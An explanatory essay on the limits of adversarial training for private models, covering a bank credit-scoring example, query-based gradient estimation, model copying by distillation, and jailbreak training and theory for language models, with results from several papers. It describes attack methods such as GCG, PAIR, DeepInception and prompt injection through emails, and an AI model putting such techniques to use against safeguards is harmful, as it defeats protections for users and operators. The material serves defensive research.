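# Why adversarial training alone does not protect a private AI model

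## What adversarial training does, and what the owner of a private model has to protect

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer generates attacks on the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer despite them. The attacks are adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered or written to make a model behave wrongly. Researchers used such inputs to fool spam filters in 2004, and about a decade later two groups independently found a way to calculate them for neural networks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) recounts this history in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It reports that a great many defences have failed, and counts adversarial training among the three kinds that have held up.

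A private model is one whose owner keeps its design and weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret. Outsiders can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Whether adversarial training and this secrecy are enough depends on what the owner needs to protect.

### A bank's scoring model

Suppose a bank has a model that scores loan applications. A customer fills in a form with income, debts and the purpose of the loan, and the interface returns a probability that the customer will repay. The bank lends if the probability is above some threshold. Nobody outside the bank has the model's weights.

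Researchers have tried adversarial training on models like this. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American platform where individuals lend to each other. They picked out the fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance, share of the credit limit in use, stated purpose of the loan and postcode.

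The bank wants the model to behave correctly under attack, so that someone who is going to default cannot get a good score by adjusting a few fields. It also wants to keep secret how the model decides, because a rival could copy the model instead of paying to develop one, and a fraudster with a copy could practice attacks in private. Finally, it wants to keep the training data secret because it contains past customers' financial records. NIST classifies the first goal under integrity and the other two under privacy, with separate headings for attacks on the model and attacks on the data. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) also lists evasion (fooling a finished model) and model theft as different threats. This example assumes clean training data and a working server, which leaves out other threats such as tampering with the data.

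### What the attacker may do

No defence works against everything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. In the bank's case, the attacker wants a bad loan to look good and gains nothing if a good customer is refused. He knows only what the interface returns.

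The perturbation set, written $\Delta$, is the set of changes to an input that we assume the attacker can make. For pictures, researchers usually let every pixel value change by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$. Niewzwaag and colleagues applied this to loans by rescaling every numerical field to run from 0 to 1 and letting the manipulable ones change by at most 0.1. If incomes at our bank run from 0 to 200,000, an applicant can add or subtract up to 20,000.

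Carlini and colleagues point out that adversarial training assumes a small change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. This is true for a photograph of a cat. It is also true for a loan application if the applicant overstates their income, since the lie does not improve their ability to repay. But an applicant who really earns 20,000 more may be a better risk, and the model receives the same number in both cases. Training the model to ignore false increases in income therefore also makes it ignore some real ones.

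Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack from outside the stated threat model does not count as breaking the defence, because the defence never covered it. This is a fair rule for scientific papers, but the bank still loses the money when such an attack succeeds.

### One round of training

The objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who took its form from a much older literature on robust optimisation:

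$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an application, $y$ is the actual outcome (repaid or defaulted), and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets further from $y$. The inner max is the largest loss that any alteration $\delta$ within $\Delta$ can cause. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over all applications, and the outer min finds the weights that make the average as small as possible. Without the max and the $\delta$, the formula describes ordinary training.

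Take an applicant in the training data who defaulted. The round begins with the attack. The training program starts from a random point inside the box of allowed changes and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the *input*, that is, for each field, which direction makes the model's error grow. It moves every manipulable field one small step $\alpha$ in that direction. If a field has left the box, the program puts it back at the edge. Then it does the same again:

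$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The $\Pi$ moves the input back into the allowed box whenever a step takes it outside. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), a slightly confusing name because the search climbs the loss. Niewzwaag and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01 each, enough to cross their 0.2-wide box twice.

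The program adds the altered application to the training batch with its true label, "defaulted", and takes a normal training step, adjusting the weights to lower the loss at that point. Because the weights have changed, the old alteration may no longer fool the model, so the program starts a new search in the next round. Nicholas Carlini, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes attack and training as the same procedure, except that training adjusts the weights to lower the loss and the attack adjusts the input to raise it. Adversarial training takes more computing time because each weight update must wait for dozens of gradient calculations. Niewzwaag and colleagues used a lighter version, mixing one part attacked applications with four parts clean ones.

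If PGD misses the worst alteration, the model trains on a milder one than the formula specifies. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

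Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to the attacks it is designed for. An ordinary network recognised 99.2% of handwritten digits but only 6.4% under a crude one-step attack, while the adversarially trained version stayed above 89% against far stronger attacks. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network that scored 95.2% after ordinary training scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures after adversarial training, and 45.8% under the hardest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a network still gets right when each is attacked within the perturbation set, and 45.8% is an upper estimate of it because a better search for attacks could only lower the figure. Mądry and colleagues write that when the worst-case loss gets close to zero, the model is "perfectly robust to attacks specified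 by our attack model". At 45.8% the loss is far from zero, and even a near-zero loss would show robustness only to the specified attacks.

### The same idea for language models

A language model has no set of right answers to check its output against. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the model to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

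Both halves of the round remain. In the inner search, the program alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts each fragment of text, to make a harmful reply more likely and a refusal less likely. The weight update then shifts the model towards refusing, while a penalty term keeps its behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was before. However, $\Delta$ no longer limits the search, because Hu and colleagues set its radius to infinity and limited the attack only by the number of search steps.

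This is less reckless than it sounds, because nobody knows where the boundary should be. A photograph with 8 units added to each pixel is still the same photograph, but a jailbreak can be any text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues add in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition either, so there is no exact loss to maximise. Practitioners use approximate measures, such as counting an attack as successful if the reply opens with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". A model can avoid that opening and still give the instructions. Hu and colleagues report that models which refuse elaborate machine-made attack strings may answer the same request when someone puts it in the past tense or translates it.

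A wrong output need not look harmful. If our bank adds an assistant that reads customers' emails, the failure to worry about is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email make the assistant act against the person it works for. The assistant might then send a polite message containing somebody else's balance. That output is wrong because nobody authorised it, which a reader can't tell from the text alone.

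### Secrecy is not in the objective

The objective includes the model's weights, the alterations, the right answers and a loss, but no term for how much an outsider learns from the model's replies. If two sets of weights give the same worst-case loss, adversarial training does not favor either, even if one is much easier to copy or reveals more about past customers. Even reducing the worst-case loss to zero would not help, because a scoring model would then give excellent answers to everyone who asked, and an outsider could use those answers to train a copy.

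Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of their own large ones, a technique called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation, in which the developer can also use the large model's internal activations, from adversarial distillation, which often relies on covert or indirect access. Keeping the weights secret denies a copier those activations, but every paying customer still receives the outputs.

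Developers can train a model to keep some information secret. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes efforts to stop outsiders from extracting its models' reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI used adversarial training to teach its models to recognise and refuse such requests. The training objective can therefore protect a secret if developers define disclosing it as an error. But this works only for things the model can decline to say, and OpenAI also added classifiers and interface restrictions. The bank cannot train its model to refuse to give scores, because the scores are the product.

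### What keeping the weights private achieves

NIST calls an attack black-box if the attacker has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and read the replies, and white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. PGD as described above is a white-box attack because computing $\nabla_x L$ requires the weights. GCG, which uses gradients to build jailbreaks, is also white-box, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Keeping the weights private prevents an attacker from running either attack directly on the model.

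Keeping the network secret gives some protection, as the CIFAR-10 experiment shows. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When Mądry and colleagues ran the same attack on a separately trained copy and tested the altered pictures on the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy that had only had ordinary training, it was 86.0%. Secrecy therefore kept accuracy 14 to 36 percentage points higher, but these simulated attackers never queried the target to guide their attacks.

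An attacker who can send queries can recover much of the gradient. At our bank, he submits an application, then submits it again with a slightly higher income. He divides the difference between the two probabilities by the change in income to get the hidden slope. With four numerical fields, five queries give him the slope in all of them, so 40 steps of PGD take 200 queries. A colour photograph has thousands of inputs, so the naive version of this method needs far more queries there, which makes a short form harder to defend than a photograph. If the bank hides the probability and returns only "approved" or "declined", he can still trace the boundary between the two with repeated queries. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

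*Boundary on the Table* (2025) tried query-only attacks on eight models trained to predict credit-card approval and reports success rates from 95.7% to 100%. These figures show that keeping a model's weights private does little by itself to stop such attacks. The study leaves adversarial training to future work, so its results don't show how an adversarially trained model would fare.

Eykholt and colleagues would object that this overstates what an attacker can do, because real systems limit queries and the probing looks nothing like normal use. They are right about that, and a bank that receives 200 nearly identical applications from one person ought to notice. But the protection then comes from monitoring, a separate safeguard that the bank has to build and pay for. Monitoring is part of layered defence, which combines different safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them.

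Security engineers have a general reason to distrust a defence that relies on keeping a model's weights secret. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, provided the secret is easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying. A cryptographic key meets both conditions. The weights of a scoring model fail the first, since replacing them means training a new model, and whether they meet the second has to be tested by experiment. Carlini and colleagues also note that robustness against an attacker who holds the weights implies robustness against one who doesn't, but not the reverse. If adversarial training made the model fully robust against an attacker who holds the weights, the bank would lose only its trade secret when the model was stolen. At robust accuracies like 45.8%, the defence still depends partly on secrecy, so a thief who makes a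 good enough copy can also run PGD on it to craft attacks on the bank's model.

Relying on adversarial training alone is therefore a mistake if three claims hold up. The first is that training against a chosen set of perturbations leaves the model vulnerable to others, which would be false if robustness to the chosen attacks regularly carried over to different ones. The second is that narrow tests hide weaknesses, so an owner who checks the model against a list of known attacks will overestimate its robustness. The third is that outsiders can learn how a private model behaves, or what its owner trained it on, from the answers it gives in normal use, however well it resists being fooled.

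## Theory: what training against a fixed set of attacks can guarantee

A low worst-case loss protects the bank against every attack inside the perturbation set used in training, but not necessarily against attacks outside it.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, write $S$ for the perturbation set used in training and $T$ for the set the attacker really draws on. $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ are the model's average worst-case losses over each. If $T$ fits inside $S$, then $L_T(f) \le L_S(f)$ and the owner is safe. They call an attacker unforeseen when $T$ contains all of $S$ and more besides. The loss can then only stay the same or rise, and the owner wants to know by how much. All he can measure is $\hat L_S(f)$, the worst-case loss on his training data, so the gap between his measurement and the truth has two parts:

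$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\underbrace{L_T(f)-L_S(f)}_{\text{new attacks}}+\underbrace{L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)}_{\text{new applicants}}$$

Collecting more loan records shrinks the part due to new applicants but not necessarily the part due to new attacks, as a small example shows.

### Two attacks that no model survives

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) analysed a classification task in which any model that resists one attack is vulnerable to another. A simplified version can be worked out by hand.

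Suppose every input has 101 features. In the positive class, one strong feature has the value 1 and 100 weak features have the value 0.1 each. In the negative class, these values are −1 and −0.1. A model takes a weighted sum of the features and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. Attack A can change every feature by up to 0.2. Attack B can make a total change of up to 2, divided among the features in any way. At the bank, A would be an applicant who slightly misstates every answer, and B would be one who tells a single big lie.

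Here are the scores of three models on a positive input:

| Model | No attack | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Sum of the weak features | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| 11 × strong feature + weak features | 21 | −1.2 | −1 |

Attack A barely changes the strong feature, but it lowers each of the 100 weak features by 0.2, for a total of 20. Attack B can reverse the strong feature but can lower the weak features' sum only from 10 to 8.

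The model in the last row is a compromise that fails both attacks, and every other compromise fails at least one. If the strong feature has weight $a$ and each weak feature has weight 1, the score is $a+10$. Attack A removes $0.2a+20$ and leaves $0.8a-10$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 12.5. Under attack B, if $a$ is above 1, the attacker uses the whole budget on the strong feature and leaves $10-a$, which is positive only if $a$ is below 10, so no value of $a$ meets both conditions.

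In this example, no model can classify every input correctly under both attacks. This includes neural networks, which are not limited to weighted sums, regardless of their size or the number of training examples. Suppose A lowers every weak feature of a positive input from 0.1 to −0.1, leaving the strong feature at 1. Suppose B uses its whole budget to raise the strong feature of a negative input from −1 to 1, leaving the weak features at −0.1. Both attacks produce the same list of 101 numbers. Any model gives that list a single answer, which is wrong for one of the two inputs.

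Tramèr and Boneh's theorem covers a noisier version. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The strong feature equals $y$ with some probability $p_0$ of at least one half, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for some positive constant $\alpha$. A single weak feature is then almost useless, but the sum of them is informative: with $\alpha=2$ it gives the right class about 98% of the time. Attack A may shift every feature by $2\eta$, and attack B may spend a total of 2. Writing $R$ for a classifier's error rate under the worst alteration each attack permits, the theorem is that every classifier $f$ satisfies

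$$\tfrac12\big(R(f;A)+R(f;B)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 .$$

A model that ignores its input and always answers "positive" does equally well. The worked example is the case $d=100$, $\alpha=1$ without noise, and the proof uses the same collision. Attack A makes the weak features look exactly like a draw from the opposite class, and attack B does the same to the strong feature. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 1.

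In the same task, robustness to small changes in feature values also conflicts with robustness to small movements of the picture. Suppose the features form a grid and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, as a shift of up to three pixels would. One classifier can keep its error below 10% against the movement, and another can do so against the changes in value, but Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error across the two attacks.

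Whether one model can resist both attacks depends a good deal on their sizes. If we weaken A in the worked example to 0.15 per feature and strengthen B to a total of 3, weighted sums still fail, because A now requires $a$ above 5.9 and B requires $a$ below 5. But a non-linear rule that counts the strong feature as $+6$ or $-6$ according to its sign, then adds the weak features, works. After A, the score is $6-5=1$. Under B, the attacker must use slightly more than 1 of the total to flip the sign, which leaves less than 2 for the weak features, so the score stays above $-6+8=2$. In the noisy task, Tramèr and Boneh prove that a rule of this kind can hold its error to 35% against an attacker who picks the better of the two attacks for each input. Resisting one kind of attack therefore need not rule out resisting the other, and an owner who trains against both may gain some protection.

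The defender may then lose this robustness to a mixture of the two attacks. The attacker uses two-thirds of the weakened A to move every weak feature to zero and one-third of the strengthened B to move the strong feature to zero. Inputs from both classes are then identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for the noisy task too, where every classifier has an error of at least 50% against the mixture.

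The proofs use a data distribution chosen to make the conflict easy to analyse, and Tramèr and Boneh note that such distributions do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They conjecture that today's models rely on superficial patterns that share some properties with the weak features. The theorem refutes the general claim that, for any task, training hard enough against one attack also protects against others of similar size. It does not establish whether loan applications or photographs resemble the distribution in the proofs.

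### A ceiling on the extra damage

Dai and colleagues tried to bound the cost of new attacks instead. They split the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier on top, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of $h$ over a perturbation set is the furthest apart that two permitted versions of the same input can land, averaged over inputs:

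$$V(h,T)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

The theorem then limits the extra loss:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the fastest rate at which the classifier's output can change as the features change, and $\rho$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the output changes. An attacker can raise the loss only by changing the features. If those changes are small and the classifier and loss function don't amplify them much, the loss can't rise much.

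We can apply the theorem to the model that uses only the strong feature. We train it against the original attack A, with shifts of 0.2, and then let the attacker choose between A and the original B. The loss is 1 minus the score, or zero if the score is above 1, so $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. Over the larger set, the strong feature can range from −1 to 3, so the variation is 4 and the theorem allows the loss to rise by up to 4. The loss actually rises from 0.2 to 2, an increase of 1.8, so the bound holds but is more than twice the actual increase.

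The variation is over $T$, the larger set, which the owner doesn't know, so the bound is useful in two situations. The first is when the owner can name a larger set he is worried about. He can then estimate the variation over it and compare models, though finding the maximum requires a search like PGD, and a search that misses the worst pair gives a ceiling that is too low. The second is when variation over the training set limits variation over the larger one. In the worked example, no weighted sum varies more than ten times as much over B as over A, so halving a model's variation on A also halves the most it can vary on B.

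Dai and colleagues call a rule that converts one variation into the other an expansion function. They prove that one exists when the feature extractor is linear and reasonably well-conditioned and both sets limit the size of the change in one of the standard ways. They also show that one is not guaranteed to exist if the owner trained only on unaltered inputs. For neural networks, they measured 315 snapshots of image classifiers for each of two training attacks, taken at various stages of adversarial training. In all four pairings of training set and larger set, a straight line of fairly small slope lay above every point. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the line will hold for another network. They fitted the line after seeing the points, and every snapshot had the same network design and dataset.

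The theory suggests adding the variation over $S$ to the training objective as a penalty. This improved robustness to several unseen attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 85.9% to 72.7% for one large CIFAR-10 network. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because a model can have low variation without being useful. A model that gives every applicant the same score has no variation, and no attack would raise its loss, but it is useless even without an attack. The bound helps the model's owner only if it is small, and Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds "can be quite loose" and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

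### Rare behaviour and long prompts

The perturbation set for language models has no agreed boundary, so theorists have had to ask instead whether a user can bring out a behaviour that training has made rare but has not removed. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) shows that a user can, given a long enough prompt and some assumptions about the model.

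They describe the model's text as a mixture of two sources,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+ ,$$

where $P_-$ produces badly behaved text, $P_+$ produces well-behaved text, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. Now imagine a reader trying to guess which of two authors wrote an anonymous page. Every sentence typical of one and untypical of the other makes the reader surer. In the mixture, the weights shift with the text so far in the same way. If the prompt consists of sentences typical of $P_-$, each one multiplies the odds of the bad source by about $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the sources apart.

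The attacker therefore needs about $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences to bring the odds level. The full theorem scores behaviour from −1 (worst) to +1 (best) and assumes that the bad source averages no better than some negative score $\gamma$. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4\right).$$

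The logarithm should worry a developer, because even a large cut in the bad source's weight adds little to the length of the attack. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and the bad source has a weight of one in a billion. The attacker then needs four sentences to make the odds even. If adversarial training cuts the weight a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and picking the best-behaved one also adds 1.4 sentences to the guaranteed length. The attacker has to write more in a conversation, because the model's own refusals become part of the text and push the odds back.

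Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities on Llama, Meta's family of language models with public weights. They put $\log(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20, so between one and six sentences would make bad behaviour as likely as good. For one chat model the fitted figure was three sentences, close to the length at which its behaviour actually turned bad. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. This suggests that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to steer towards, although they offer this only as a conjecture.

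The theorem requires a source that keeps producing bad text *whatever the prompt*, and that stays distinguishable from the good source however long the text gets. A language model gives every possible sentence at least a tiny probability, but this does not guarantee that $\alpha$ is above zero and the theorem applies. A model that writes one bad sentence and then returns to refusing does not obviously contain such a source. If adversarial training taught a model to recover from a bad start, it would directly undermine this assumption, and the formula would not apply.

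The measurements don't settle this, because nobody knows how to extract the two sources from a real model. As stand-ins, Wolf and colleagues used an unmodified chat model and a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly. They tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the theory scores only the next sentence, whereas working instructions for a weapon run to many sentences and have to be correct. The attacker also had the weights needed to build the bad copy. An outsider attacking a private model doesn't have them, though the theorem requires only that the prompt exist.

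Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, because it takes a longer prompt to make a better-trained model misbehave. But the attack prompts are only one to six sentences long, so a bank that set the limit low enough to stop them would also cut off customers describing an ordinary problem with a mortgage.

### Training on short attacks to stop long ones

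*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It studies jailbreaks in which the attacker appends a machine-made suffix to a harmful request. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more computation to generate in training. The paper claims that to defend against suffixes of length $M$, a developer needs to train only on suffixes whose length grows like $\sqrt M$. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffixes need only double in length.

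They proved this for a drastically simplified model, a transformer with one linear layer. Its prompt is a list of $N$ worked examples of a hidden linear rule, each with $d$ features, and it has to apply the rule to a new case. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may distort each one by a limited amount. After adversarial training, the model's expected squared error under attack is at most

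$$C_1\,d \;+\; C_2\,\frac{d^2}{N} \;+\; C_3\,N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}.$$

Here $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants, and $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the suffix lengths in training and in the attack. Only the last term depends on these lengths, and it stays constant if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. The guarantee therefore extends beyond the training set, since longer suffixes give the attacker options that were not available in training. It is still modest, because the bound may already be high even if it does not rise as attacks lengthen. The last term includes a factor of $N^2$, and no amount of training removes the first term. The proof also requires that the suffix not be too long compared with the original prompt, and the training it analyses minimises an upper bound on the worst-case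 loss because the loss itself was too hard to handle.

Fu and colleagues' theorem is about linear regression, so they also ran experiments on five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models against suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (fragments of text) generated with GCG, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The attack success rate was the share of 100 harmful requests for which a judge model classified the jailbreak as successful. When the attack also used GCG, the success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token attacks. This training took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

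The pattern was less consistent for other ways of generating suffixes. Two of these attacks hardly ever worked after training, so length could make little difference. On one model, Llama-3-8B, the success rate of another suffix attack stayed at or below 50% but showed no correlation with the ratio. Jailbreaks without a suffix gave mixed results. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, fell from 76% to zero on Vicuna-7B after training on 20-token suffixes. PAIR, in which a second language model composes the jailbreak, succeeded on 84% of requests before training and still succeeded on 42% to 55% afterward. Lengthening the training suffix brought no steady improvement against PAIR, because the square-root rule is about length and PAIR doesn't rely on it.

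Fu and colleagues' result is consistent with Wolf and colleagues'. Fu and colleagues limit the size of the distortions and the length of the suffix that their simplified model faces. They prove an upper bound on the model's error, but that bound is not near zero. Wolf and colleagues let the attacker use any sentences and ask only whether some prompt succeeds.

### From possible failures to actual ones

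There is therefore no general theoretical guarantee outside the perturbation set. Tramèr and Boneh's task is a counterexample to any guarantee meant to hold for all data and all attacks. Narrower guarantees remain possible where the new attacks are similar to the old ones, as with longer suffixes or slightly larger shifts. An owner who wants to rely on such a guarantee has to argue that attackers will use only similar attacks, even though they have a strong incentive to try others.

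Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position* that a single model is unlikely to resist every attack people will eventually invent, and that researchers should also judge a defence by how fast it recovers. They propose one limit on the error under known attacks, a looser limit for a new attack when it first appears, and a deadline for an updated model to meet the stricter limit again. They offer this as a judgement about where research is heading and don't claim to have proved it, but it seems the sensible response to the mathematics. Their proposal assumes that the owner notices the new attack. Our bank may learn that an application was false only when the borrower stops paying, which could be a year after it made the loan.

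None of these results gives a failure rate for a real system. The proofs assume that the attacker finds the worst input without having to search for it, while a real attacker has to search with limited queries and may give up. The data may also be easier than the worst case. Robustness may carry over to new attacks for reasons that no theorem yet explains, as it apparently did with DeepInception, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

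## Experiments that train against one attack and test with another

In most experiments on this question, researchers train a model against one attack, then test it with another that was not used in training. They compare its score with that of an undefended model and, where they can, with that of a model trained against the second attack. The score should be close to that of the model trained against the second attack if robustness carries over, and close to the undefended model's if it doesn't.

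### Image classifiers

Many of the early experiments used photographs, where attacks are easy to define and people can check that an altered picture still shows the same thing. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) covered 32 attacks of five types and found that a network robust to one type was not necessarily robust to the others.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran a clear version of the experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained copies of one network design against four attacks and tested every copy against all four. The per-pixel attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The total-distance attack may change values by any amounts whose squares add up to no more than 1. Warping shifts parts of the picture slightly sideways or up and down, and recolouring changes its colours. The figures are percentages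 of pictures classified correctly:

| Trained on | Unaltered | Per-pixel | Total distance | Warping | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Per-pixel | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| Total distance | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| Warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

The network trained against per-pixel changes has 49.0% robust accuracy on that attack but 4.8% on warping, and the network trained against warping has 0.1% on per-pixel changes. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the results for the first three attacks as the baseline for its own defence.

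Some robustness does carry over. The network trained on per-pixel changes gets 54.5% under recolouring, only about ten points below the network trained on recolouring itself. This makes sense, since both attacks alter colour values without moving anything. The per-pixel and total-distance attacks also overlap, but each allows changes that the other does not. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a total distance of about 1.7, which exceeds the total-distance attack's limit. That attack can instead concentrate its changes on a few pixels and alter those by far more than 8/255. The theory therefore gives no guarantee in either direction, and robustness carries over only in part.

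An attacker who can try all four attacks and keep whichever works succeeds much more often than you would expect from the separate columns. The network trained on per-pixel changes classifies only 1.0% of pictures correctly under every one of the four attacks, and the network trained on total distance classifies 4.0%.

One remedy is to train on all four attacks. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model on whichever attack did the most damage to each picture, it classified 21.4% of pictures correctly under all four. However, its robust accuracy against per-pixel changes fell to 25.7%, about half of what training against that attack alone gives, and training took about four times as long because every attack had to run on every picture.

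### More training against the same attack

Training harder on one attack can make a network worse against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them with eight attacks. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack relative to the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, so a score of 100 means the network did as well as the best one trained on it. Their score for unforeseen attacks is the average of the scores for six attacks, including simulated fog and snow.

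This is what happened as they raised the largest per-pixel change allowed in training, on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Largest change in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Per-pixel score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

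Both scores rise up to a change of 4. Beyond 8, the network keeps getting better at resisting the attack it trains on, at least up to 16, but its unforeseen score falls. An owner who tested only with per-pixel attacks would choose 16. Compared with stopping at 4, he would lose about nine points of ordinary accuracy and five points of unforeseen robustness, even though the network would score higher on his test. Every adversarially trained network in the table still has at least twice the unforeseen score of the undefended one.

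The choice of training attack also matters. Training against total-distance attacks raised the unforeseen score to 50.7, higher than training against per-pixel attacks alone. Using both kinds of attack doubled the computation but raised the score only to 50.9.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in the 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, rebuilt the benchmark, called ImageNet-UA, with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack adds some kind of distortion to the picture and uses PGD to find its most damaging form. The wood attack, for example, overlays a pattern of rings and adjusts the rings until the classifier fails. Other attacks draw snowflakes or coloured polygons, or lower the picture's resolution block by block. Developers may not train on the eight attacks used for scoring, while the attacker has the model's weights. The score is the plain average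 of accuracy under those eight attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here $\varepsilon_A$ is the strength of attack $A$. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that the picture's content stays recognisable at this strength. The scores aren't comparable with those of the 2019 version, which used different attacks and a different scale.

ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classifies 1.6% of attacked pictures after ordinary training, 10.0% after training on per-pixel changes and 13.9% after training on changes measured by total distance. Adversarial training therefore raises accuracy more than sixfold, but the network still gets more than 85% of attacked pictures wrong. It also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.1% to about 55%.

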